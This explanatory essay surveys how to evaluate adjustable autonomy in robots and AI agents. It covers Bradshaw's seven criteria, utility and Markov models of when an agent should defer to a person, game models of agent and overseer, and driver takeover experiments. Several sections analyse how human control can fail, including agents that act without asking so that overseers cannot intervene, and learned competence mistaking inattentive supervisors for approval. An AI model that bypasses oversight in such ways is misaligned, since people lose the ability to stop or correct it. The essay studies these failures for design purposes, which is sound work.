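# How to judge adjustable autonomy: controllability, predictability, survivability, safety, adaptability and task performance

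## What is adjusted, and the seven criteria for judging it

A machine has adjustable autonomy if what it may or must do without a person can change while it runs. A person, the machine itself or a third component can make the change. One of the simplest examples, from Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz's *Autonomy Reconsidered*, is a clothes dryer with a moisture sensor. The dryer normally sets its own heat by how damp the clothes are, but the owner can override it with a fixed heat level. Aircraft autopilots, remotely operated robots and partly self-driving cars also have adjustable autonomy. So do many AI agents, which are programs that plan tasks and carry them out with software tools, and are now usually built on a large language model.

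Robotics researchers came to adjustable autonomy by considering the range between teleoperation, in which a person steers each of a machine's movements from a distance, and full autonomy, in which nobody intervenes. Most useful machines belong somewhere between the two, and the best level of autonomy can change during a job. Several groups studied this range under names such as sliding autonomy, collaborative control and mixed-initiative interaction. One of them, around Jeffrey Bradshaw at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, set out a vocabulary for it in *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2004). A footnote in that chapter lists seven criteria for judging how well the adjustment works.

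### What a machine can do and what it may do

In ordinary speech, "autonomous" describes both a machine that can manage by itself and one that nobody controls. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish *self-sufficiency*, a machine's capability of taking care of itself, from *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. An employee who knows how to approve a large payment but has to ask a manager first is self-sufficient in that matter but not self-directed.

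Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, turn the distinction into overlapping sets of actions. The outermost set holds every action that the system has a name for. Inside it lie the actions that are possible in the present circumstances, and inside those the actions that a given actor, human or machine, is capable of. Capability depends on the actor's own knowledge and skill and on whatever resources it can draw on at that moment. So far this is pure description. Prescription comes in with policies: explicit rules, changeable at run time, that permit, forbid or require an action. The permitted actions cut across the other sets, and the overlap gives what is actually open to the actors:

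$$\text{available} = \text{possible} \cap \text{permitted}$$

Some available actions a machine can achieve alone, while others need a partner.

An agent's permissions can exceed its capabilities, leaving it free to attempt tasks it will probably do badly. They can also be too narrow, so that work the agent could do well waits for a person. According to Jung and colleagues, one goal for whoever adjusts the permissions is to keep the permitted range within the range that the agent can probably achieve.

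People who deploy AI agents have recently made the same distinction. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from staff at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each agent once for what it is technically capable of and once for how much the organisation authorises it to do. The capability rating sets the maximum permission, but the organisation can grant less. In their worked case, a data-engineering agent already in deployment, they rated the capability high and deliberately held the permission lower. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and use "autonomy" only for the permission side, which they define as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without user involvement. They show how a developer can vary this without changing the model, its tools or its environment. "More autonomous" can therefore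 mean "more capable" in Bradshaw's vocabulary but not in Feng's.

### Four things to adjust

What would a person actually change? *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) complains that the work on AI agents has drawn up levels of autonomy without a systematic account of the tactics for moving an agent from one to another. Bradshaw and colleagues had at least a list of the things one can move, and there are four. Take a drone that inspects a chemical plant:

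- **Permissions.** The operator lets the drone fly over the car park, which was off limits until now.
- **Obligations.** The operator requires the drone to report its position every ten seconds, or drops a standing duty to photograph every weld.
- **Possibilities.** Somebody opens a hangar door, and a flight through the hangar, which no drone could have made before, becomes possible.
- **Capabilities.** A technician fits a larger battery, or a human pilot stands by to help with landings in wind.

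Strictly, only permissions and obligations concern what a machine may or must do. Possibilities and capabilities belong on the list because permission should follow ability. When a drone's battery runs down, for example, the distance it is permitted to fly should shrink too. Changing one of the four can also make up for limits in another. Jung and colleagues point out that if an agent can achieve too little, one can remove obstacles in its environment, widen its permissions, give it outside help or relieve it of obligations. Removing an obligation helps because duties use resources. A drone that no longer has to photograph every weld can fly further with the same permissions and hardware. However, a larger range of actions takes more computation to search, which is one reason they give for ruling out some actions, or making them compulsory, in advance.

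The dryer's owner illustrates *adaptable* automation, in which the person changes the level of autonomy. In *adaptive* automation, the machine changes it. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that holds the glide path but disengages when it can no longer guarantee the path, for instance in bad weather. The third arrangement puts the rules in separate software. KAoS, built by Bradshaw's group, stores policies outside the agents and enforces them without changing the agents' code or needing their cooperation. This matters most when an agent is faulty or malicious, since it may not cooperate. In 2004 KAoS could change policies and resolve conflicts between them, but a method for deciding *when* to change them, arguably the harder problem, was still in development.

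Jung and colleagues argue that a system can have too much autonomy or too little. They compare one with too much to a small child alone in city streets at rush hour, a danger to others and to itself, and add that a capable actor under too many constraints never realises its potential. They look for a point between convenience, where people hand over as much work as they can, and comfort, where people keep whatever they don't trust the system to do properly. The right point depends on the consequences of a mistake as much as on the machine. Zheng and colleagues compare a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where a programmer can undo them, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, where the effects can't be undone.

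It also may not make sense to describe autonomy as "more" or "less" at all. If the drone gets wider permissions and heavier obligations at the same time, it is unclear whether its autonomy has gone up or down. Jung and colleagues argue that because autonomy has several dimensions, we should not even try to map it onto a single line, which would be a problem for any scheme of numbered levels.

### The seven criteria

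If more autonomy isn't the goal, a designer needs another way to tell good adjustment from bad, and the footnote provides one. The definitions in the table follow the footnote, and the columns on what to observe and in which unit give one way to measure each criterion. In the definition of controllability, an *authorised human* is a person entitled to prevent, stop, enable or start the machine's actions.

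| Criterion | Definition | What to observe | Possible unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Ability to stay effective through unforeseen software or hardware failures | Behaviour before, during and after a failure | Share of normal effectiveness kept; seconds to recover |
| Safety | Ability to prevent specified classes of dangerous actions or situations | Dangerous actions attempted and completed | Rate per attempt or per hour |
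| Predictability | How closely people's forecasts of the machine's behaviour match what it does | Forecasts recorded in advance, set beside a log | Correlation |
| Controllability | How quickly an authorised human can prevent, stop, enable or start the machine's actions | Delay between a command and the change in behaviour | Seconds |
| Effectiveness | How closely what the machine does matches what people wanted it to do | People's stated wishes, set beside a log | Correlation |
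| Adaptability | Ability to respond to changes in context | Results before and after a change in the surroundings | Results lost; seconds to adjust |
| Task performance | Overall economic and cognitive costs and benefits of the work | Output, money, time and mental effort | Utility |

Utility, in the last row, is a number given to each outcome according to how much it is wanted, so that gains and losses of different kinds can be added. How to weight them is a question for decision theory.

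Bradshaw and colleagues give the list when noting that their chapter does not address how to evaluate the quality of adjustable autonomy. A slightly altered version appears in a passage on future work in *Toward Trustworthy Adjustable Autonomy in KAoS* (2005), from the same group. Neither passage reports a test, so the checklist's authority rests on the group's experience building such systems.

The 2004 footnote defines controllability as immediacy alone, while the KAoS text defines it as how quickly and how effectively the authorised human can act on the machine. The wider definition is clearly better, because a stop command that arrives within half a second but leaves one of the robot's arms moving is fast but not effective. The KAoS text also leaves out task performance. The six remaining criteria all describe how the system behaves, and none measures whether the work was worth its cost.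 A machine could satisfy all six and still be slower and more expensive than a person doing the same work.

Some of the definitions depend on each other or overlap. Survivability means staying effective, so scoring it requires a score for effectiveness. It also overlaps with adaptability. A broken motor is a failure and a sudden fog is a change of context, but a lost radio link could count as either. Predictability and effectiveness both compare behaviour with what people have in mind, but they are independent because people can expect something they don't want. For example, regular passengers can predict the departure of a train that always leaves ten minutes late, even though they want it to leave on time.

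### From a criterion to a number

A criterion is a quality that somebody wants, and a measure is a procedure that turns observations into a number. Controllability, for example, is a criterion. One measure of it is how many seconds a machine's arm takes to come to rest after someone presses the stop button, and another is the share of stop commands that work. The same machine can score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

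Even the choice of statistic can mislead. Suppose drivers forecast the speed of an automated car at twenty junctions, and the car goes exactly 10 km/h faster than they forecast every time. The correlation between forecast and actual speed is 1, even though every forecast is wrong.

Goodrich and colleagues provide a neat case of a measure that does its job and is still easy to misread. They want to capture how much a robot needs to rely on others. They take its *behaviour potential*, $BP$, the set of all courses of events that its algorithm can produce within a time limit, and its *success potential*, $SP$, the part of that set in which it reaches its goal. The ratio of their sizes is what they call fulfilment:

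$$\text{fulfilment} = \frac{|SP|}{|BP|}$$

A score of 1 means that the robot succeeds from any starting point without help. A thermostat whose only task is to cool a room to a set temperature scores 1, although its behaviour potential is so small that it can hardly do anything. The score also depends on things outside the algorithm. The thermostat scores 1 with a strong enough air conditioner and a limit of twenty minutes, but with a weak unit or a limit of two minutes, it fails on hot afternoons and its score drops. The score measures only self-sufficiency, so a robot with a fulfilment of 1 could still be under orders to ask before every move.

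The mismatch between criterion and measure is a current problem for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs test tasks but not what it does without asking. To address this, Feng and colleagues propose measuring how much user involvement the agent requests.

### The machine, the mechanism and the team

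Evaluators also need to state whether a score applies to the machine, to the mechanism that adjusts it (such as a stop button, a handover procedure or a policy server), or to the team of machine and people who work together.

The distinction between mechanism and team is clearest in timing. Jung and colleagues report that adding a policy to KAoS usually took less than 340 milliseconds. That was respectable for the mechanism in 2004, but it covers only the software's share of the delay. If an operator needs ten seconds to notice that a robot is heading for the stairs, and then adds a policy forbidding the stairs, the team's controllability is more than ten seconds, and faster software would barely change it.

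*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which judging the machine alone and judging the team gave different results. At Delft University of Technology, 24 students each played a simple computer game with a software agent. The two had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. They couldn't see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room where they stood. Every student played at four settings. At the lowest, the student commanded each elementary step, such as going to a room or picking up a block. The second setting bundled some steps together. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose where to look. At the highest, the agent could finish the whole job alone after a single command. Its neglect time was then unlimited.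 Neglect time is how long a machine can work without human attention before its performance falls below an accepted level. The experimenters programmed the agent never to make a mistake, so that no result could come from misplaced trust in a faulty partner.

More autonomy kept the agent busier and reduced the burden on students, but the team did not benefit to the same extent. The agent stood idle far less, and students needed fewer commands and ranked it as less demanding to work with. However, they reported less awareness of what the agent was doing and would do next. At the highest setting, the agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often than at any other. When both players wasted effort by carrying blocks of the same colour, it was almost always at this setting. Half of the ten blocks lost in the whole experiment were also lost there, though ten is a small number. The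 time to finish the job did not differ significantly between settings (p = 0.20).

Johnson and colleagues point out that the highest setting was not the fastest for 83 percent of the students, or 20 out of 24. This doesn't establish that the highest setting slowed teams down, because if all four settings were equivalent, chance alone would make any one of them not the fastest for about 75 percent of the students, or 18 out of 24. The evidence on awareness and blocking is much firmer, but it comes from an agent that reported completed tasks and nothing else. The experimenters designed it that way to see what happens when nobody provides for coordination. An agent that announced which block it was going for might well have avoided most of the collisions. The experiment also doesn't test the adjustment mechanism, since each run kept to one setting throughout and the students could not change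 it when trouble began.

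## Theory: weighing the criteria in one decision

Unlike the game at Delft, a system with adjustable autonomy needs a way to decide during a job whether the machine or a person should act next. Most such decisions improve a few of the seven criteria at the expense of others. The usual approach in theory is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

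### The robot with a broken beeper

*Kaa* (2005) describes a component that Bradshaw's group added to KAoS to decide when the system should change its rules. The component, also called Kaa (short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy"), computes the expected utility of a change, such as suspending an obligation or widening a permission. It makes the change only if that utility is higher than the expected utility of leaving the rules alone.

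In one of the group's examples, a robot must beep before it moves so that people nearby can get out of the way. When the beeper breaks, the robot can still drive, but doing so would violate the rule, so it stands still. Kaa can either keep the rule, which stops the work, or suspend it, which lets the robot continue without warning anyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a job is worth 50, standing still is worth 0 and hitting somebody is worth −10,000. If working without the beep raises the chance of hitting somebody by 1 in 1,000 per job, the expected loss is 10. Suspending the rule is then worth 50 − 10 = 40, so Kaa should suspend it. In a crowded corridor, where the chance might rise by 1 in 100, the expected loss is 100, so the robot should stay where it is. The two options are equally good when the chance rises by 1 in 200.

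Suspending the rule improves task performance, because the work gets done, and survivability, because the robot stays useful through a hardware failure. Effectiveness probably improves too, since people wanted the job done. Safety gets worse. Predictability also gets worse, because bystanders relied on the beep to know when the robot was about to move. Controllability suffers a little, because a supervisor loses a few seconds' notice to press the stop button. Kaa's comparison reduces all these effects to a single number.

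The wording of the rule also matters a great deal. In KAoS, an operator can require robots to warn before moving without specifying how. A robot with a broken beeper could then flash its lights and keep working, and nobody would need to suspend the rule. A comparison of utilities could select this option only if someone had included it.

### When to stop waiting for an answer

Kaa's choice in this example doesn't depend on anyone answering a question. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied cases where a person would make the better decision but may not respond in time. They studied this problem because they were building software assistants to manage meetings for their own research group.

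Earlier methods mostly made a one-off choice between letting the agent decide (A) and handing the decision to the human and waiting (H). Scerri and colleagues replaced this with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are planned sequences of moves. In the strategy HA, the agent asks the human and takes the decision back if no answer comes. A further move, D, allows more time for the decision by changing the team's plans, for example by delaying a meeting by 15 minutes. In HDHA, the agent asks the human, makes more time, asks again and finally decides alone.

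The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to answer by a given time, how much the team loses while it waits, and what it costs to change the plans. Write $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ for the value of the human's and the agent's decision, $p(t)$ for the probability density of an answer at time $t$, and $W(t)$ for the cost of waiting until then. The expected utility of asking first and taking the decision back after $T$ minutes is

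$$EU(T)=\int_0^T p(t)\,\big[Q_H-W(t)\big]\,dt+\Big(1-\int_0^T p(t)\,dt\Big)\big[Q_A-W(T)\big]$$

The integral on the left covers the cases where the person answers in time, and the rest covers those where the agent has to decide itself.

Here is a constructed example. The human's decision is worth 10 and the machine's 6. Answers arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 a minute, so the average wait is ten minutes, and waiting $t$ minutes costs $0.01t^2$. Asking itself is free. The machine should keep waiting as long as one more minute brings in more than it costs. An answer would improve the decision by 4 and arrives at a rate of 0.1 a minute, so waiting gains 0.4 a minute. The marginal cost of waiting, which is the derivative of $0.01t^2$, is $0.02t$. The best time to give up is when the two are equal:

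$$0.1\times(10-6)=0.02\,T \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=20$$

| What the machine does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decides at once | 6 |
| Asks, then decides after 5 minutes | 7.39 |
| Asks, then decides after 20 minutes | 8.27 |
| Asks and waits indefinitely | 8 |

With the 20-minute limit, the person answers in time in about 86 percent of cases. A badly chosen limit, such as the five-minute one, can be worse than no limit.

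Now suppose that every minute of waiting costs the same amount, $c$. Another minute still gains 0.4, so if waiting is worthwhile at the start it remains worthwhile for ever, and if it isn't, it never becomes so. At $c=0.3$ the machine should wait indefinitely, for an expected utility of 10 − 3 = 7. At $c=0.5$, waiting would bring only 5, and the machine should decide at once. No time limit ever beats both of these options. (At exactly 0.4, every strategy is worth 6.)

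Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. If the cost of waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a response stays constant, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person. Somewhat surprisingly, a large total cost of waiting isn't a reason to set a limit, because the cost already incurred can't be recovered. All that matters is whether waiting the next minute is less worthwhile than waiting the last. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of a constant response rate. Someone who hasn't replied for an hour may well be asleep or on a plane, so the chance of an answer in the next minute is probably falling, and a falling chance can justify a time limit even when the cost per minute is constant.

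The same calculation applies to actions that gain more time for an answer. Suppose that 20 minutes have passed in the example without an answer, and that the machine can postpone the meeting, which resets the cost of waiting to zero. Deciding now would be worth 6. Postponing and waiting for up to another 20 minutes would be worth 8.27, minus the cost of postponing. The cost of the first 20 minutes is the same either way, so it can be ignored. The machine should therefore postpone if doing so costs less than 2.27.

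In a version of the model where the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, Scerri and colleagues show that changing plans to gain time is most useful when the person is neither very likely nor very unlikely to respond, since extra time makes little difference if the person is about to answer anyway or can't be reached. They also prove that any number of postponements can be optimal, given some combination of penalties and response probabilities. In their experiments, agents tended to make more decisions alone when the penalty for changing plans was very low or very high than when it was in between.

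### Planning ahead with a Markov decision process

To choose among such strategies while the situation keeps changing, Scerri and colleagues use a *Markov decision process*. This is a description of a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. It assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, so the route by which the agent arrived there doesn't matter. The solution is a table with the best action for every state. (Researchers usually call this table a "policy", but it is not a policy in the KAoS sense.)

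One standard way to compute the table is to give each state a value and keep updating the values until they agree with each other:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the average value of the states that action may lead to. The agent's choice therefore accounts for later consequences, for instance that one long postponement will annoy people less than a string of short ones.

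In the simplest version, a state records who has control, whether that person or agent has answered, and what time it is. The agent can transfer control, wait or change the plans. For meetings, the researchers added features such as the user's location and divided time into fine steps, which gave 2,800 states per meeting. The reward is a weighted sum of several terms. It rises if a person answers, if the meeting takes place and if the user attends. It falls if the agent moves the meeting, keeps people waiting or interrupts the user, and a phone message lowers it more than a dialog box on the user's screen. Another term, which comes close to representing predictability, penalises any gap between the time the team expects the user to arrive and the time the agent expects.

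### Weighted sums and hard limits

A weighted sum lets a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another, however bad the loss. For example, suppose one invented robot design scores 9 out of 10 for safety, 1 for controllability and 10 for task performance, and another scores 6 on all three. With equal weights, the first design wins by 20 to 18, although its stop button hardly ever works. If controllability counts double, the first design loses by 21 to 24. Someone who saw only the totals would not know that people can stop the second robot but mostly can't stop the first.

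Averages over many jobs can also hide a loss. At an extra risk of 1 in 1,000, suspending the beeper rule had a net value of 40 per job. Over a thousand jobs that comes to 40,000, but on average the robot hits one more person than it would with a working beeper. Suspending the rule still has the higher weighted sum on every job. A warehouse that regards such a collision as unacceptable could give collisions more weight until this changes, but a hard limit, which excludes certain actions or outcomes whatever the benefit, would be more direct.

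Scerri and colleagues use hard limits alongside their weights. They put an infinite penalty on postponing a meeting for the fourth time, so the agent never does it. Users can also forbid or require particular actions and states. Some prohibited their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others insisted on making certain decisions themselves. The probability of reaching a forbidden state must be zero, so the agent also may not take an action that might lead to a state in which every option breaks a rule.

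Hard limits work well for things the agent chooses itself, like postponing a meeting, but much less well for outcomes that also depend on the world. A robot that shares a corridor with people can't reduce the probability of a collision to zero, so if collisions carried an infinite penalty, it could never move. A limit on collisions therefore has to tolerate some probability, say 1 in 100,000 jobs, and choosing that number is about as hard as choosing a weight. A hard limit also stops a robot whose risk is slightly above the threshold, even if it is carrying urgently needed medicine. Hard limits probably make most sense for the machine's own actions, such as ignoring a stop command, and weights make more sense where people would accept a trade-off.

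### Does adaptivity cost predictability?

Bradshaw and colleagues claim that a machine loses some predictability as it becomes more adaptive. This is intuitive, since people have more to forecast when a machine does different things in different circumstances, but the loss may not be inevitable.

Suppose that a machine follows a fixed rule which determines its behaviour $B$ from the context $C$, and that a person knows the rule. Let $K$ stand for what the person knows about the context. Then

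$$H(B\mid K)\le H(C\mid K)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The person can't be more uncertain about the behaviour than about the context that determines it. For a machine that always does the same thing, the left-hand side is zero, so adaptation can never make the machine *more* predictable to somebody who knows the rule. However, it needn't make the machine less predictable either. If the person can see everything that the machine responds to, the uncertainty stays at zero. A heater that comes on below 18 degrees adapts to the room, and anyone with a thermometer can predict it.

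The claim is much stronger when people don't know the rule. Nobody will memorise a table of 2,800 states, so a user of the meeting agent has to guess what it will do. But people who don't know the rule often expect a machine to adapt, and are surprised when it doesn't. Passengers would be alarmed if an automated car drove into fog without slowing down. So the claim is only a reasonable rule of thumb for complicated machines. It also suggests a remedy, which is to show people the context the machine is responding to.

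### Learning how much autonomy people will accept

Scerri and colleagues had to estimate people's responses in advance. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe robots and vehicles that learn the responses on the job. A *competence-aware system* chooses both an action and the level of autonomy at which to carry it out. Their main example has four levels:

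- no autonomy, where a person does the task;
- verified autonomy, where the machine needs approval before it acts;
- supervised autonomy, where the machine acts while a person watches and can override it;
- unsupervised autonomy, where no person takes part.

The system plans with a model closely related to the Markov decision process above, in which the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The total cost combines the cost of the action, the cost of operating at a given level of autonomy and the cost to the human, most simply as a weighted sum. An *autonomy profile* also sets a hard limit by listing the levels that the machine may use for each action in each state, and the machine may only consider plans that respect it.

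The system learns the probability of each kind of feedback: approval or refusal at the verified level, and an override or no override at the supervised level. In a constructed example, a delivery robot reaches a door. Having a person open it has a cost of 10, and asking for approval to open it has a cost of 3. If the person refuses, they have to open the door themselves, at a further cost of 10. With a probability $q$ of approval, the average cost of asking is $3+10(1-q)$, which is less than 10 when $q$ exceeds 0.3. Without exploration, a robot that starts with an estimate of $q$ below 0.3 would never ask, and so would never discover that people usually approve.

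Exploration is risky when it means trying out more autonomy, so Basich and colleagues add *gated exploration*, in which the machine must get a person's permission before trying a level that its profile rules out. This preserves some controllability while the machine adapts.

Basich and colleagues equate a machine's true competence with the highest level of autonomy it can handle without human overrides. But a supervisor who has stopped paying attention doesn't override anything either, and the machine can't tell the two situations apart. The system learns how people react to its actions, which is a good guide to safety only if people are watching and know what to look for. The model also leaves out the handover itself, so it doesn't capture the waiting problem above.

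### A game between an agent and its overseer

In the models so far, only the machine plans, and people are represented as probabilities. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats the person as a second player who also makes choices. An existing AI agent proposes an action, then either plays (goes ahead) or asks. At the same moment as the agent makes that choice, the person chooses to trust or to oversee.

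| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | Proposed action goes ahead | Person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The top right cell shows that if the agent plays, the person can't stop it. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to represent situations where forced intervention would be infeasible or too expensive, and to isolate what would make an agent defer voluntarily. Controllability here depends entirely on the agent's willingness to ask.

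Their main theorem rests on two assumptions. One is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single shared function, the potential $\Phi$, tracks what each player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. Each player's value is then the potential plus a private term that only the other player's behaviour can affect:

$$V_{\text{agent}}=\Phi+U_{\text{agent}}(\text{person's behaviour})$$
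$$V_{\text{person}}=\Phi+U_{\text{person}}(\text{agent's behaviour})$$

The other, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that the person's private term doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Roughly, people don't enjoy being asked for its own sake. Given both assumptions, if an agent benefits from playing instead of asking in some state, the switch can't harm the person.

Because the person's behaviour stays the same, the agent's private term does too, so all of the agent's gain must come from $\Phi$. The person's value contains the same $\Phi$, and the person's private term doesn't fall, so the person can't end up worse off.

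The logic is sound, but most of the difficulty is in the first assumption. The easiest way to satisfy it is to give both players the same reward, and then the theorem is almost trivial, because whatever helps one player helps the other by definition. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this and present the assumptions as specifications for a designer to meet. They also show that if each player's reward can depart from the shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can leave the person worse off by up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on each future step relative to the one before it. With $\gamma=0.99$ this is $400\kappa$, so even small differences between the players' rewards can make the guarantee weak.

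For safety, the designer lists the unsafe actions, and the shared reward includes a penalty for carrying one out and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If the two players can behave in ways that never lead to an unsafe action, one of those ways needs the least oversight, and neither player can safely reduce the oversight penalties further by changing only their own behavior. This treats safety as a hard limit, but under a mild extra condition, Overman and Bayati get the same solution from a weighted sum with a large enough penalty. The choice between weights and limits therefore matters less when complete safety is achievable with a bounded loss of reward. The robot in the corridor has no such option. A further result is that if each correction reduces task performance by at most $\varepsilon$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

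The experimenters tried the scheme in a small grid world, where they put lava across a route an agent had already learned. The overseer could only substitute a random safe move. After training, the agent no longer entered the lava, and the two players had cut their rate of intervention from about 50 to 28 percent. In a second test, two language models learned the roles of agent and overseer on simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent asked 99.4 percent of the time at risky steps and 3.9 percent at safe ones. This shows that two learners can coordinate, but it isn't evidence about human oversight, because no human took part and the experimenters built the tasks so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe next step.

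Real overseers often know less than the agent about the action in front of them. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, extends the model to this case with a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors detect that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator can't see. Grabbing the item is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so for her the expected value is

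$$0.7\times430-0.3\times840=49$$

This is positive, so she would trust the robot even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change anything, so the robot goes ahead, and the stack will probably fall.

The harm happens even though both players want the same thing. It would be avoided if the robot asked only when it detected a hazard and the operator knew this, because she would then know from the question to stop the robot. Tong puts the team's gain from this shared understanding at 96. The result also depends on the operator's estimate. If she had put the chance of a hazard at 35 percent instead of 30, the expected value would have been −14.5, and she would have overseen the robot without any signal.

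### Where the numbers come from

All of these models depend on probabilities, and an error in one can make a bad strategy look like the best. In the waiting example, suppose the person takes 50 minutes to answer on average instead of ten. The machine should then give up after four minutes, for an expected utility of 6.16. If it still waits the 20 minutes that were best for the ten-minute average, it gets 4.24, which is worse than never asking. If it waits indefinitely, it gets −40. Errors this large are quite possible. Scerri and colleagues estimated that their users took five minutes to answer a dialog box on a workstation but an hour to answer a message on a handheld device, so an agent that was wrong about where its user was could misjudge the response time by a factor of twelve.

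A machine can learn how quickly people answer because they answer often, but accidents are too rare for it to learn their probability as easily. If a robot's jobs are independent and equally risky, it needs to complete about 3,000 of them without a collision before anyone can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per job. Until then, the collision risk used in the utility calculation is mostly somebody's judgement.

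More data of this kind wouldn't help set the weights. Nobody can learn from a record of collisions how bad a collision is compared with a late delivery, so somebody has to decide. Scerri and colleagues doubted that ordinary users could express what they know as a reward function, which is partly why they let users state simple prohibitions. Overman and Bayati leave it to people to specify the list of unsafe actions, the penalty and the costs of oversight. In the beeper example, the break-even risk of 1 in 200 follows from treating a collision as 200 times as bad as a job left undone. A warehouse manager may choose a very different ratio from the people who walk the aisles.

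## Experiments on taking back control: controllability

The models in the last section treat a person's response as a single random delay. Experiments with human participants can measure the parts of that delay separately. They can also show whether the intervention worked, which is the other component of controllability.

### The steps of an intervention

Suppose a delivery robot turns into a corridor where the floor has wet paint, and a supervisor needs to stop it. She has to notice the robot, understand where it is heading, decide to stop it and press the button, and then the robot has to stop. How soon she notices depends on where she is looking and whether anything alerts her. Understanding takes longer if she hasn't been following the robot's work. Deciding takes longer if she has several options, such as sending the robot round another way. Pressing the button takes longer if it is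 in another room or her hands are full. The robot then takes time to stop, because the command has to reach it and its brakes don't work instantly.

Some of these steps are easy to time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists four common measures: the time until the driver's gaze responds, the eyes are on the road, the hands are on the wheel, and the driver intervenes. Understanding is harder to time because it has no visible sign.

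The steps also overlap, so a driver may grab the wheel before working out what is wrong. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes evidence that drivers who are more aware of their surroundings get their hands back on the wheel sooner. However, they don't always take control sooner, especially in complex situations, and they don't necessarily drive better afterwards, so hands on the wheel are weak evidence that the driver is in control.

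### Four different powers

The definition of controllability names four powers, and each needs its own test.

| Power | In an automated car | In a software agent | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Driver blocks a lane change before it begins | User refuses a purchase that the agent proposes | Share of blocked actions that never begin |
| Stop | Driver brakes to end automated driving | User halts a deletion of files | Time to halt, and what happens in the meantime |
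| Enable | Driver switches on permission for automatic lane changes | User gives the agent access to a folder | Time until the permission works, and whether it opens anything else |
| Start | Driver hands the steering to the car | User orders a backup | Time until the action begins, and share of orders that work |

A machine that stops promptly when ordered may still carry out an action the operator has blocked, or take a minute to start an urgent job. Stopping at once may also be unsafe. Guidance from the University of York discusses systems that have to keep operating until they reach a state of minimum risk, which for an automated car could mean being stopped at the side of the road. The useful measure for such a car is the time from the order until it has stopped there, because measuring only how quickly it stops would favour a car that cut its engine in the middle lane, which is far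 more dangerous.

Most of the experimental evidence is about a demanding form of the power to stop. A driver who takes over from an automated car has to end the automated driving and then drive the car.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. In each experiment, a car drove itself until a takeover request or a critical event on the road, and the researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. Some cars had partial automation, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout. Most had higher levels of automation, which allow the driver to do something else until the car requests a takeover.

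The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate a cause. An asterisk marks comparisons based on five or fewer studies.

| Difference between the two conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
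| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Driver doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Request given, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
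| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one* | −1.41 s |

The direction of some of these effects is more certain than their size. In a statistical model that controlled for other differences between the experiments, a handheld device raised a typical takeover time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, which is less than half the increase in the table. It still makes sense that holding something slows people down. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, another meta-analysis, also finds longer takeover times after activities that occupy the hands or block the view of the road.

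The first row of the table is the most important for interpreting the rest. It shows that people take longer to take back control when they have more time. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds on average, while drivers in a different experiment, who had a 60-second countdown, took 19.8 seconds. The second group presumably took longer because they could check their mirrors and adjust their seats first, so their times reflect motivation more than ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same distinction could explain why they found no consistent effect of age, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but choose to take over promptly even when they don't need to.

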